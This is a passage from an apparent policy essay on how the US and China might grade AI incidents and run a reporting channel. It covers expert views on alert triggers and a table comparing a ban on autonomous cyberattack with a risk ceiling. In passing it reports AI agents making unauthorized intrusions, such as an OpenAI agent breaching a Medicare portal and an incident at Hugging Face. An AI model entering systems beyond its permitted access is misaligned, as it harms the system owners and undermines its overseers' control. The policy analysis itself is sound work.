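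Levels also suit damage that accumulates slowly better than a danger that could become irreversible at the first serious incident. A sensible version would flatly prohibit, at the top level, the few acts that governments would never want repeated. The lowest level would depend only on a simple fact, such as whether an AI agent had entered another country's systems without permission, so officials could send the first notice before anyone had assessed the damage. Disputes over grading would still arise at the middle levels, where they would do less harm.

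### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China could have begun setting such levels in the autumn of 2026. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls these "SI incidents", because the American term for AI is now "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls them "AI-related incidents". Neither government said what an incident was. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

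Before the summit, the United States had proposed a mechanism for incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). On 10 November Bessent, who led the American preparations, spoke of prompt alerts about "serious incidents" but did not define the term or give a starting date. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

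The Shenzhen summit of 19 November does not seem to have changed this. The main AI result Bessent described afterwards was the understanding about human control of military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included even that. As of late November 2026, neither government had published a trigger for the incident channel or announced that the channel was working.

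Specialists who spoke to VOA before the summit expected different events to trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese ministry what OpenAI's agent did to the Medicare portal, Washington would have to send an alert under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

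Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for four weeks before it told the agency concerned, and a hotline between two governments is no use if neither knows that anything has happened. A working hotline could raise the chance that a crossing is noticed, and it would let a government explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack, but it would not be a red line because it carries no threat of consequences.

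The following table compares the two limits at each stage of a response, going by what happened in these two cases.

| Stage | Ban on autonomous cyberattack | Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone must find the intrusion, which took days at Hugging Face and up to eight weeks for the Medicare portal | Estimators can react to warnings before an intrusion, if the developer shares them |
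| Establishing | The entry itself is a plain fact once the developer admits it; care, intent and state responsibility take longer | A published estimate gives a definite date, but panels that agree on the facts can land on either side of the ceiling |
| Acting | Governments can excuse the breach as an accident, a minor matter or a domestic one | Governments can point to experts with a lower estimate or to safeguards added since |
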